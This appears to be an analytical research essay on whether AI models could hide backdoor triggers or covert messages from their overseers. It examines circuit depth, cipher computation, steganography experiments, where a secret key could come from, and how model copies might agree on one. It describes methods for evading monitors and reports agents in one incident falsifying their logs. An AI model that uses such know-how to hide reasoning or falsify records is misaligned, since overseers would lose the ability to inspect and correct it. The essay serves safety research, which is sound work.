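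However, this training only rewards the model for ignoring false triggers, and it doesn't reward misbehaving on the real one. If testers never produce the real trigger, the bad behaviour survives only because nothing in training removes it. In Anthropic's experiments, the behaviour had also survived other safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. But people had put the behaviour there, and a year is an easy trigger to guess. The result shows that training can make a model respond more precisely to an existing trigger, which is still far from turning that trigger into a keyed one.

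### Whether studying gradient descent could rule it out

Developers might also penalise a model for what they detect with tools that read its internal activity. This could teach the model to stop having dangerous thoughts, or to have them in forms the tools can't read. In that case the tools would be the monitor, and the proofs about white-box hiding would be relevant to what training rewards.

Some safety researchers argue that this could be safe even with imperfect tools. Developers would only have to show that gradient descent wouldn't find a way to fool the tools, which is a weaker requirement than showing that no such way exists. People can also study gradient descent. If developers understood the reason for each proposed change to the weights, they could check whether it removed the dangerous thought or only disguised it.

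This idea is attractive because it addresses the gap in the worst-case proofs. The parity results are a modest example of the knowledge it needs. They prove that gradient descent can't find certain functions under stated conditions, and the work on small parities shows that researchers can detect progress that doesn't show up in the loss. However, Abbe and Sandon's result means that any guarantee would have to account for the starting network. For reinforcement learning, that is a pretrained language model, and nobody understands these models well enough to say what training could easily find from there.

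A more cautious proposal is to keep the tools out of the loss and use them only to check the finished model. If the check finds something dangerous, developers discard the model and start again. This puts much less pressure on the model to fool the tools, because a rejection provides no gradient for changing the weights. But repeated rejection still selects for models that pass the check, including dangerous ones it misses. Suppose a check passes every safe model and 1% of dangerous ones. If one training run in ten produces a safe model, about 8% of the models that pass will be dangerous, but if one run in a thousand does, the share rises to about 91%.

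Inspecting the model throughout training might help, since a model has to become deceptive before it can deliberately hide from inspectors, and they might notice the change while it is still visible. This would work best against deliberate hiding, because selection can also favour a model whose harmless-looking habits happen to defeat the inspection tools, and inspectors would then have no deceptive thought to catch.

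## Whether a model could carry out the computation

To hide something cryptographically, a model would have to do the arithmetic, and UK AISI objects that a language model's internal circuits are usually too shallow for strong steganography. This matters most for the scheming model of the third view, which has learned cryptography from textbooks but may not be able to carry it out internally, just as most people know how to do long division but few could divide one twenty-digit number by another in their heads.

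A model can compute within a forward pass, which is one run of the network that produces a single output token (a word or part of a word). It can also work through the steps in its chain of thought, or write a program and run it. UK AISI's objection concerns the forward pass.

### Why a forward pass has a fixed number of steps

A circuit passes values through gates that each perform one simple operation. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's *depth* as the length of the longest path from any input to the output. This is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many processors are available. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but if you add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on, only ten steps happen in sequence. Other calculations seem impossible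 to speed up like this, because each step needs the result of the one before.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones. Information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through a token the model has written. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but adds very little depth.

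A single layer contains many operations in sequence, so a network's depth is much greater than its number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of between 4,490 and 11,662 for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different unit, a gate that can perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers and return one. For a standard transformer, they give the approximate formula

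depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, S is the length of the input in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a chain of thought deeper than 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep.

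### An estimate for SHA-256

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and many signature schemes and keyed functions use it. It runs 64 rounds, each starting from the results of the previous one. Each round includes seven additions of 32-bit numbers and some bitwise operations. The figures below are rough estimates.

A fast circuit built from ordinary logic gates, which each take two single bits, can add two 32-bit numbers in about 12 steps. If six of the operations in each of SHA-256's 64 rounds have to happen in sequence, the whole computation would be up to 64 × 6 × 12 ≈ 4,600 gates deep. That seems far too deep for a network with 100 layers.

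But a layer does far more than a gate. In the units of Sheffield and colleagues, adding two 32-bit numbers takes one gate, so SHA-256 has a depth of 64 × 6 = 384. A network with 100 layers, a d of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600, or about 22 times the depth of SHA-256.

This second comparison overstates what the network can do. Most of the network's depth is used to add up long lists, and it can't perform other operations partway through a sum. Computing a hash function requires conditional steps, such as carrying a one when needed, and each layer allows only one or two of them in sequence. With 100 layers for 64 rounds, the network has about one and a half layers per round. Each round has to combine bits and then add the results with carries, so even a purpose-built network would probably need at least two layers per round, or 128 in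 all.

SHA-256 therefore probably doesn't fit into one forward pass of a 100-layer network, but it may need only about twice that many layers. Other standard functions need far fewer. AES-128 has only ten rounds, so at two or three layers per round, it would take 20 to 30 layers. If a network were wide enough and had the key, depth alone would not stop it from running AES.

### Strong cryptography can be shallow

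Complexity theorists have studied the same question for transformers in general. They compare transformers to circuits made of *threshold gates*, which take any number of inputs and switch on if enough of them are on, much like a simple artificial neuron. The class TC⁰ contains the functions that such circuits can compute when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

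*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a single pass of a transformer can't compute anything outside TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2k)d can simulate a transformer with d layers, where k is the depth of a threshold circuit that can add up a list of the transformer's numbers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for precision far beyond anything practical.

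This limit still leaves room for strong cryptography. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed pseudorandom functions that can be computed in TC⁰, in work that *Pseudorandom Functions in NC¹ from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) traces back to 1997. Their best-known design mostly involves multiplying a long list of large numbers, which threshold circuits can do at a fixed depth. According to *Separating Circuits* (2021), pseudorandom functions exist in TC⁰ if factoring is hard, or if computing discrete logarithms, another standard problem in number theory, is hard. Fixed-depth circuits with only AND and OR gates can't compute pseudorandom functions, because a fairly fast test can distinguish their outputs from random ones. Threshold circuits apparently can compute them because threshold gates can count.

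Cryptographers are still finding shallow constructions. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) concerns pseudorandomness in TC⁰ based on lattice problems. Unlike factoring, these problems have no known efficient quantum algorithm.

Decryption can take even fewer layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a result by Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov about a lattice-based encryption scheme. To decrypt a bit, the keyholder only has to check whether the encrypted message passes all of a set of tests, each of which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A network can do this in two layers, with the first running all the tests at once and a single unit in the second checking whether they all passed.

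The trigger checks discussed earlier also vary in depth. Multiplying two primes and comparing the result with RSA-2048 can be done in TC⁰. The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues needs a circuit that verifies a signature, and the circuit's depth depends on the signature scheme.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves a partial converse, that transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute everything in TC⁰ if they get enough *pause tokens*, which carry no information but let the network do more computation in parallel. So for every function in TC⁰, including Naor and Reingold's, there are transformer weights that compute it.

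However, these theorems don't show that a pseudorandom function with a secure key length would fit into any existing model. A fixed depth could be ten layers or ten thousand, and a number of gates that grows as a power of the input length can still be far too large to build.

### What the objection still excludes

The depth limit excludes long calculations that can't be done in parallel. A time-lock puzzle is designed so that extra processors don't help, so a sufficiently long one can't be solved in a single forward pass. This limit affects the filter theorem of Ball and colleagues, which relies on such puzzles. A language model would have to spread the solution over many tokens, and a monitor that read those tokens might notice.

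A more important restriction is that training has to find weights that can run the cipher. Klivans and Sherstov proved their result to show a limit on learning. If the lattice problem is hard, no efficient method can learn to predict the decryption function from examples, whatever kind of program it uses to make its predictions. So although two layers are enough to compute the function, an efficient learner that sees only its inputs and outputs won't find the right weights. As with parity, though, this applies only to learning somebody else's key.

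A scheming model's textbook knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because being able to recite the steps of AES doesn't give a network internal circuits that perform them. Only training, or someone editing the weights, can create those circuits. The sceptics' argument therefore also applies to the third view when the hiding has to happen inside a forward pass.

The depth limit could also change, because it depends on how developers design their models. Some experimental models pass their internal state straight back to the first layer instead of writing words between steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that 1,000 such steps would give a model 1,000 times the depth of one forward pass. A 100-layer network would then be equivalent to 100,000 layers in sequence, enough for several hundred SHA-256 computations at the estimated 128 layers each.

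*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a less extreme case, a Google model that refines a whole block of text over repeated steps. The model's hidden depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can interpret what passes between the steps, but only 1.1 times if people can.

Ordinary scaling has had much less effect on depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even so, Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. The cause is unclear, though Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed.

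### What models can do without writing out the steps

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models answer questions without writing any reasoning first. It used more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was just over three minutes. This length of time has doubled roughly every year for six years, and the median forecast is that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

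A person would need many hours to work out one SHA-256 hash by hand. This suggests that the general abilities models pick up in training are far from enough to run a standard hash function internally, though the comparison between people and models is loose, since a network with the right circuits could do the same work in an instant.

In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested steganographic reasoning, which is closer to the threat. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while working on a hidden task. The prompt told it how to disguise the hidden content. Karpov switched off the models' separate reasoning text and excluded models that didn't allow this, so they could write only in the visible answer.

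The counting task tested concealment with almost no reasoning, since the model only had to hide a simple sequence of numbers specified in the prompt. Karpov gave this task to 34 models from six families, in more than ten thousand trials. In the reasoning tasks, the model had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while concealing its working. Only five models took this harder test, three versions of Claude and two of GPT-5.4.

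Some models did well at hiding alone. With sequences totalling four digits, Claude Opus 4.5 concealed 92% of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. At 50 digits, it concealed 12% of the numbers correctly. It concealed sequences of eight single-digit numbers without error in every trial. Another Claude model, acting as a monitor, caught about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's single-digit messages.

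For the reasoning tasks, Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model, looking for a level at which it solved nearly every problem when it could write out its working but only about 30% when it had to answer immediately. He then kept the problems that the model solved with written working and failed without it, because hidden working should help on these.

A model could still have reached a correct answer without using the disguised text. Each token it writes involves another forward pass, and the extra computation might help regardless of which token it writes. Karpov therefore had the models write 400 dots before answering. Like the pause tokens in the theorem, the dots carry no information but allow the network more computation. If a model does no better with disguised reasoning than with dots, there is no sign that the disguised text carried any useful reasoning.

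A trial counted as a success if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when answering immediately and when writing dots. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the success rate never exceeded 11% and was zero in most.

Karpov also used McNemar's test to compare disguised working with dots. The test uses only the problems on which exactly one method succeeded. Disguised working counted as a success only if the answer was right and the monitor saw no open reasoning about the hidden problem.

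| Model | Only disguised working succeeded | Only dots succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that the dots did better than disguised working for every model. The evidence is overwhelming for the Claude models but weak for the other two. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the 9 to 18 for one of these models would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 11 to 14 for the other about 69%. A safer conclusion is that disguised working never clearly beat the dots. Simplifying the instructions for the disguise, in case they were distracting the models, didn't change this.

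Karpov has suggested online that the combination is so hard because every step must fit within a single forward pass. To continue a hidden calculation, the model has to recover the previous value from the text, work out the next one and disguise it, in that order, and each step uses some of the available depth. He also raises the possibility that, in the counting task, the model works out the whole sequence before it starts writing.

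The models may have failed from lack of practice as well as lack of depth. Karpov only prompted the models, whereas Schulz and colleagues trained theirs, and some of those learned to hide a multi-step calculation. Models are also getting better at the hiding part. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy on the counting task rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. Karpov used only one kind of disguise for the reasoning tasks and a single monitor, so the results don't cover schemes a model might devise for itself.

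His disguise had no cryptographic strength, because anyone who knew the method could read the hidden content. For a cryptographic version, a model would have to carry out a cipher's computation in each forward pass along with everything else. The models that failed the easier task were therefore very unlikely to manage this one, at least without training for it.

### Writing the steps down, or running a program

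A model that can't do a calculation internally may still be able to do it by writing out the steps or using a computer. Both options remove the limit on depth, but they also give an overseer more to inspect.

| Where the model computes | What limits it | What an overseer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Fixed depth, and circuits that training must already have produced | The network's weights and internal activity |
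| Chain of thought | Length of the text and accuracy of each step | The written steps |
| Program | Very little, for standard ciphers | The program, its inputs and its outputs |

A model can write down the result of one step in its chain of thought and use it in the next forward pass, so 64 rounds in sequence are no longer a problem in principle. Accuracy is a problem, because hashing a short message with SHA-256 takes 600 additions of 32-bit numbers, as well as the bit-by-bit operations, and a mistake in any of them will almost certainly ruin the result. A model that gets each addition right 99% of the time would get all 600 right about once in 400 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed slightly more than half the time.

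A model that wrote out these steps would reveal them to the monitor, along with the key. It could try to disguise the steps, but it would need a second hiding scheme that runs inside forward passes. If that scheme is weak, a monitor that breaks it can read the key and everything the key protects. Strong cryptography in the chain of thought therefore doesn't get around the depth limit unless the model can already hide things well in single forward passes.

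Attempts to make models reason directly in coded text have had limited success. Karpov cites Guo and colleagues (2025), who tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that the models could reason effectively only in trivial ones. Models can reason in simple schemes that are common on the internet, but a monitor can decode those immediately.

Tools already made a clear difference with GPT-4. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists the abilities a model needs for steganography that no efficient observer can detect, including encryption with a shared key and a good sense of what it would normally write. GPT-4 could not encrypt this way unaided, though it managed a simple letter-shifting cipher 54% of the time. It could encrypt when the researchers gave it a code interpreter, which runs programs for the model. In a separate test of much cruder steganography,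 pairs of models got a message past an overseer about 26% of the time.

Motwani and colleagues also argued that the early layers of a network could in principle compute a cryptographic hash function, because some such functions need circuits that grow only in proportion to the size of the input. The argument holds only if those layers can fit the circuit, and it does not cover whether training would produce it.

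More recent benchmarks mostly measure knowledge of cryptography. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 challenges to break a flawed system, and 30 proofs. The best models matched or beat human experts at remembering concepts, exploiting common weaknesses and writing routine proofs. These results support the premise that a capable model would know which method to use and could recognise a badly implemented one, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the model could run the method without help.

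*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) tests whether models can recover 4,509 texts encrypted by nine methods, including AES, which it rates as hard. A model's failure to break AES is little evidence of whether it could encrypt with AES, since nobody else can break it either. A benchmark that gave models a key and asked them to encrypt in a single forward pass would be much more informative.

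A model that can execute code can do the computation easily. Standard software libraries include AES and SHA-256, which the model can call in a few lines of code. Some agents in the July 2026 incident already used digital signatures.

If the model runs a program, though, developers can log the code, its inputs and its outputs, and run it again later. If the inputs included the key, developers can use it to read whatever the model encrypted. The program's output also has to return to the model as text before it can influence what the model writes next. Ordinary software uses encryption constantly, so a call to a cryptographic library isn't suspicious in itself, and an overseer would have to check what each call was for. Motwani and colleagues suggest restricting agents to a list of trusted tools, which would reduce how much the overseer has to check.

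Logs are useful only if the model can't change them. Some agents in the July incident falsified parts of their logs. Developers who rely on logs to catch hidden computation therefore need to store them where the agents have no access.

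## Where the secret key would come from and whether copies would agree on it

A model that can run a cipher still needs a key that its overseer doesn't have. Kerckhoffs's principle, which Claude Shannon shortened to "the enemy knows the system", holds that security should depend on the key alone. The principle came out of military experience. An army that issues the same cipher machine to thousands of operators will eventually lose one, and a former official at the US National Security Agency recalled the standard assumption that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Replacing every machine takes years, but operators can change a key overnight.

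A developer overseeing its own model has the weights and can run as many copies as it likes in any situation it can simulate, so an unusual code gives the model little lasting protection. The model needs a secret that the developer lacks, but the developer can also access most of the places where the model might get one.

### Decoding with a copy

Suppose one instance hides a message in a report, and another instance of the same model reads the report and recovers the message. What the second instance does can be written as

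output = M(c, s, r),

where M is the model, s is the report, c is everything else in the instance's context, and r stands for the random numbers that pick its tokens. A developer with full logs has all of these and can run the receiver again. If the receiver could decode the message, so can the developer's copy. No cryptographic assumption prevents this, because the developer isn't breaking the cipher. It is running the intended recipient.

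For this reason, some researchers consider a hidden code without a private key a limited danger. A monitor can give the suspicious text to the same model and ask what it means. In the coin-flip experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a monitor could have interrupted the model and asked what its invented labels stood for.

However, having a model that can decode a message doesn't guarantee that the developer will learn its contents. The model may decode the message silently and act on it only later, or, if it is scheming, lie about what it has read.

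The developer can still experiment on the copy by replacing the report with a paraphrase and comparing what the copy does next. If the copy deletes a file in 30% of a thousand replays with the original and 10% of a thousand with the paraphrase, chance can't explain the difference. The developer would know that something in the wording mattered, so the steganography would have failed even if the developer didn't know what the message was. But this works only if the message affects behaviour in a situation that the developer replays. An instruction to act next year, or only on a particular customer's network, might have no visible effect.

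### A key in the weights

The objection is weakest where it assumes that having the weights means having the key. Networks usually spread each piece of information over many weights, which also store other information. A search for the key would therefore have to try different ways of reading the weights as well as different places to look, and nobody has a list of those ways. If a 128-bit key were instead stored as 128 consecutive bits in the weight file, it would be easy to find. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has about 1.6 × 10¹³ places where the key could start, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would finish in under five hours.

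Obfuscation could make the search harder, since in some cases it can turn a program that contains a key into one that uses the key without revealing it. This would protect the key but not necessarily the messages, because the developer could get the network to run the obfuscated decoder and then read the output. If the decoder ran only when the model's inputs indicated that it was unobserved, the developer would have to simulate that situation convincingly. The main practical difficulty would therefore be getting the decoder to run, and the strength of the cipher would matter much less.

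*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that a model's internal representations can reveal a keyed channel even if its content can't be read, so even a partial view of the internals may help detect one.

A model whose defection trigger is a valid digital signature needs only the verification key, which can be public. The signing key isn't in the weights, so inspecting them couldn't reveal it, and a copy of the model could recognise a signature but not produce one. The argument that anyone with the weights can extract the key, which is strong against secret messages between copies, therefore doesn't apply to this kind of trigger. However, someone else must hold the signing key, or the trigger can never be set off.

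If the key is in the weights, anyone who has them could potentially extract it, including a thief, or the whole public if the developer releases the model. The developer could also test the copies of the network saved during training, one by one, to find when the ability to decode first appeared.

### A key in what the copies have read

Two instances working on the same project may have read the same files or exchanged messages for hours. They could in principle base a key on something in this shared context. A monitor that saw only the messages between them wouldn't have all of this context, but a developer with full logs would.

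A key taken from a passage in the logs is weak against anyone who has them. A log of a million words contains about a billion passages of up to a thousand words, so the key has a strength of only about 30 bits. If the instances could also choose among a thousand ways of turning a passage into a key, the strength would rise to about 40 bits, far short of 128.

Instances might instead develop private conventions as they work together. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that agents with fixed weights and no codebook learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, although a monitor read every message. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that an outside observer generally can't predict or reproduce conventions learned this way.

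That is a good reply to a monitor that judges messages one at a time or starts watching late. It is less convincing against a developer that kept the entire history, because the history is the key in this case, and the developer can feed it to a fresh copy to give it the same experience as the receiver. Replaying a long history may take a lot of computation, but the amount grows roughly in proportion to the history's length, whereas the work of guessing a real cipher's key doubles with every added bit.

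### A key from outside

Most proofs about hidden messages assume that the sender and receiver already have a secret key. The talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* describes two prisoners who plan an escape by sending letters through a warden who reads them all. They had committed a crime together, so they had a chance to exchange a key before their arrest. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) also relies on a secret key. It gives a method of hiding messages in a model's answers so that nobody without the key can distinguish those answers from ordinary ones.

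For an AI system, the outside party might be an employee, an attacker who has slipped material into the training data, or a computer that the model uses but the developer doesn't log. Any key this party sends the model has to arrive through training data, a prompt or a tool, and the developer can record all three. The developer might not recognise the key among everything else, but it would be in the records if they later became suspicious and searched for it.

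The developer is worse off if the outside party keeps the signing key and gives the model only the verification key, because none of the developer's records would then contain the secret. This is the safest arrangement for a hidden trigger, and the 2022 backdoor theorem uses it. But in that theorem a person builds the backdoor, so it offers little support for the idea that training alone could produce a usable keyed trigger.

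### Agreeing on a key in public

Copies don't necessarily need to share a secret in advance. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have known how two strangers can agree on a key while an enemy reads every message between them. Each party chooses a private random number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its private number with the value it received, which gives both the same key. Someone who has seen only the two values can't feasibly compute the key.

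Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026), in *Undetectable Conversations Between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange*, apply this idea to AI agents run by different organisations. They study whether two agents can hold a secret conversation inside an ordinary one while keeping the transcript computationally indistinguishable from an honest exchange, including when the agents start with no shared secret. Ordinary key exchange would not be enough, because its messages would look out of place in, for example, a business negotiation. The exchanged values have to look random so that the agents can hide them in their choice of words, and the method has to tolerate errors in transmission.

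Key exchange is the best answer to the claim that copies could never agree on a key under observation. The copies would need to share only the method, which the overseer may also know. But each copy also needs a private random number, and no proof can protect against an overseer who has those numbers, since that overseer can repeat every calculation.

A language model has few places to keep a secret number. It carries only the text so far and internal values computed from that text from one token to the next. If it writes the number in its chain of thought, a monitor can read it. If it derives the number internally, a developer could, in principle, find it by rerunning the same weights on the same text. The developer can also record the random numbers used to pick tokens, although small rounding differences can keep a rerun from matching exactly. Public-key methods therefore offer the most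 protection against an overseer who sees only the conversation, such as a company whose agent is negotiating with somebody else's. They offer much less against a developer that runs both agents and logs everything.

An overseer who relays the agents' messages can impersonate each agent to the other, agree on a separate key with each, and read everything they send each other. To prevent this, the agents need a way to recognise each other. Cryptographers have designed covert key exchanges in which members of a group identify one another by certificates, while their messages look random to outsiders. But if any copy of the model counts as a member, the overseer can join by running a copy.

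### If nobody chose a key

In the detection game, a defender who had the attacker's key could easily recognise the backdoor. ARC hopes that a record of training could serve the same purpose. The key exists in the game because the attacker chose it at random before building anything. Ordinary training has no attacker, so it isn't obvious that there would be a key to recover.

Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. Together with the code and data, these determine the finished network, apart from rounding differences. A developer who stores all of them therefore has the information that determines any secret in the network, but extracting the secret may take an infeasible amount of work. Similarly, the number RSA-2048 determines its own prime factors, but knowing the number doesn't make it feasible to find them.

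A record of an attacker's work would be easy to use because the key would appear in it before the backdoor. A record of training is much harder to use because it consists of an enormous number of small adjustments, none marked as the moment a key appeared. It would probably still help, since it shows how each part of the network developed.

Inputs can also be hard to find when no key exists. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that some honestly trained networks contain colliding inputs that no efficient search will find, and nobody holds a secret that reveals them. A defection trigger of this kind would be harmless unless the right input happened to appear, as it would in Christiano's example if somebody published the factors of RSA-2048.

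An instance that receives a hidden message from another instance has to decode it, so something in the receiver must do the job of a key. That something might be a set of learned habits rather than a string of 128 random bits. Security proofs assume that someone drew the key at random from a huge set, and they show that an attacker fails for nearly every key in the set. Learned habits don't come from such a draw, so the proofs don't cover them. A code based on learned habits might still be hard to break, but no one could show that it provides cryptographic concealment.

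### The arithmetic of agreement

If two instances work out a key separately, they must arrive at exactly the same one, because a good cipher produces gibberish when even one bit of the key is wrong. If each bit of a 128-bit key matches independently with probability p, the whole key matches with probability p¹²⁸.

| Chance that each bit matches | Average number of mismatched bits | Chance that the whole key matches |
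|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.4 | 0.14% |
| 0.99 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 88% |

Several things would lower p. Language models normally pick each token at random from a weighted list, so the same model often answers the same question differently. Instances also work in different contexts, and one that has spent an hour debugging software may not choose the way a fresh one would. Later fine-tuning changes the weights. If each round of fine-tuning altered 1% of the bits, the chance of a match with the original key would fall from 28% after one round to about 0.16% after five. This would be a particular problem for messages a model left for its successors.

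The assumption that bits match independently is crude, though. Copies of a model that has memorised the opening digits of pi will probably all reproduce a long run of them perfectly, but a string that everybody knows is no use as a key.

A receiver that can run a program can also recover from a few wrong bits in its key. About 350,000 keys differ from a given 128-bit key in three bits or fewer, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. If each bit matches with probability 0.99, the right key is among them 96% of the time. If the probability is 0.95, the receiver would have to try about 5.7 billion keys for a 54% chance of finding the right one.

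Cryptographers also have methods that let two parties with slightly different versions of a secret agree on a single version by exchanging extra information in public. If 5% of the bits differ, this exchange reveals at least about 0.29 bits of the secret for every bit they started with, so they need to start with roughly 180 bits to end up with 128. The objection that copies would disagree about some bits is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

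The greater difficulty is that copies who agree because they think alike can't keep their choice from someone who has another copy. Let pᵢ be the probability that an instance chooses key i. Two instances choosing separately agree with probability Σpᵢ². Since no pᵢ is larger than the largest one, p_max, and the probabilities add up to 1,

Σpᵢ² ≤ p_max · Σpᵢ = p_max.

The model's most common key comes up at least as often as two instances produce the same key. If two instances agree half the time, an overseer who runs the model repeatedly and guesses its most common key will be right at least half the time. The overseer's chance can be as low as 1 in 2¹²⁸ only if the instances agree no more often than that. Error correction doesn't change this, because the overseer's copy can make the same corrections.

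The inequality applies only if the overseer samples the choices that the model makes when it is really trying to reach another instance. A scheming model that recognised the test could choose differently, so the overseer might fail to elicit the behaviour despite having the necessary weights.

### What happens when models try to agree

If two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 without talking and win a prize only if they match, many choose 1, 50 or 100 because these numbers stand out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this type that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, although people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions when trying to coordinate. Models from the same family agreed with one another more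 often.

More reasoning didn't help. Aharon and colleagues found that one model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then fell back on arbitrary rules, such as picking the first option in a shuffled list. The models also did badly on questions that required common sense about numbers. In any case, matching on one option from a short list is much easier than matching on 128 bits. An option that stands out to both players will probably also stand out to an eavesdropper.

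*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that separate instances often chose the same family of hiding scheme. But when the scheme had to be undetectable, they never matched on every setting in 100 samples per model without tools. A larger sample might have produced a few matches.

Another group of researchers tested whether identical models share a private channel through their weights. They asked various models to encode a short message by any method that didn't involve running code, then asked the same model or a different one to decode it. At first, the researchers supplied the key, a list of numbers. OpenAI's o3-mini was particularly good at encoding, but models from DeepSeek and Google decoded its messages as well as it did, so sharing weights gave no advantage.

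The researchers then had each model choose its own key, the Latin name of a bird species. GPT-4.1 decoded about half of the messages it had encoded correctly, and other models did worse. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases that mentioned one species. The fine-tuned model became more likely to choose that species, and no other model could decode its messages.

They concluded that training data can give a model a secret key that human overseers can't get. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. There are only about 11,000 bird species, so the key has less than 14 bits, and a monitor that suspected the method could try every name in a moment. A developer could also look in the fine-tuning data, where the chosen species appears repeatedly. The comparison was with different models, so the result shows that an outsider may fail to guess a model's habits, but not that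 a developer with a copy of the fine-tuned model would fail.

When the researchers asked o3-mini to hide a message in innocent-looking text, using the list of numbers as the key, it often ignored the key. Anyone could then decode the message as easily as the intended receiver. The model also made simple mistakes in applying its cipher, which access to a computer would probably prevent.

*Scales of AI Covert Communication* (Ding, Engels and Yang, 2025) studied whether language models could agree on an encryption method over repeated attempts. It was a final project by three MIT students for a cryptography course, so its results deserve less weight than published research. In the main experiment, two models received the same key, a whole number from 1 to 32. One also received a secret number from the same range and had to encrypt it for the other. Neither knew what method the other would use.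 After each of 20 rounds, they learned only whether the message had got through.

Two copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded about 40% of the time at first, or 55% if the sender could give its answer as a formula for a computer to evaluate. After 20 rounds, they succeeded 95% of the time. Without the formulas, Gemini paired with Meta's Llama 3.3 did worse after 20 rounds than either model did with a copy of itself. Llama nearly always used the same operation, while Gemini tried several, which may explain some of the differences.

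This is reasonable evidence that models can settle on a shared method with very little feedback. But the students supplied the key, and Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy may know the method. The experiment also had no eavesdropper, and one who guessed the secret number would have been right about 3% of the time.

Ding and colleagues also trained tiny networks from random starting weights to encrypt a single bit. The sender and receiver networks shared a key, and an adversary network tried to read the message without it. The best solution is a one-time pad, which flips the message bit or leaves it alone depending on a random key bit and can't be broken if nobody reuses the key. Training didn't find this solution, and the sender often got stuck sending 0 every time, so neither the adversary nor the receiver could learn the message. When the researchers built the right operation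 into the sender or the receiver, the other network learned to match it. They note that a better training method might succeed from scratch.

In their last experiment, one copy of Gemini hid a message in a summary of *Moby Dick* and another copy tried to recover it. The pair succeeded 91% of the time with a one-bit message, compared with 50% for guessing, and did worse with longer messages. Sending a 128-bit key one bit at a time at that success rate, without correcting errors, would work about once in 175,000 attempts. A single bit can still matter because, as Schroeder de Witt argues, the parties can use even a tiny channel to send the fact that would do the most damage.

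The overseer in that experiment was also a copy of Gemini, with the same weights as the receiver. The receiver had an advantage only because another copy had told it and the sender which method to use. There was no key, so an overseer that learned the method could have read every message.

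## Whether weaker hiding would already be enough

A model doesn't need cryptography to hide something from overseers who can't follow its work. ARC suspects that trained networks may be too complex for anyone to find the few places where they misbehave, even without exact obfuscation. A false step in a long, ordinary argument can be similarly hard to find, and if a judge already misses it, the model gains little by hiding it more thoroughly.

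### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and a colleague proposed *AI debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. They hoped that an honest debater could expose a lie by steering the debate towards one small claim that the judge can check.

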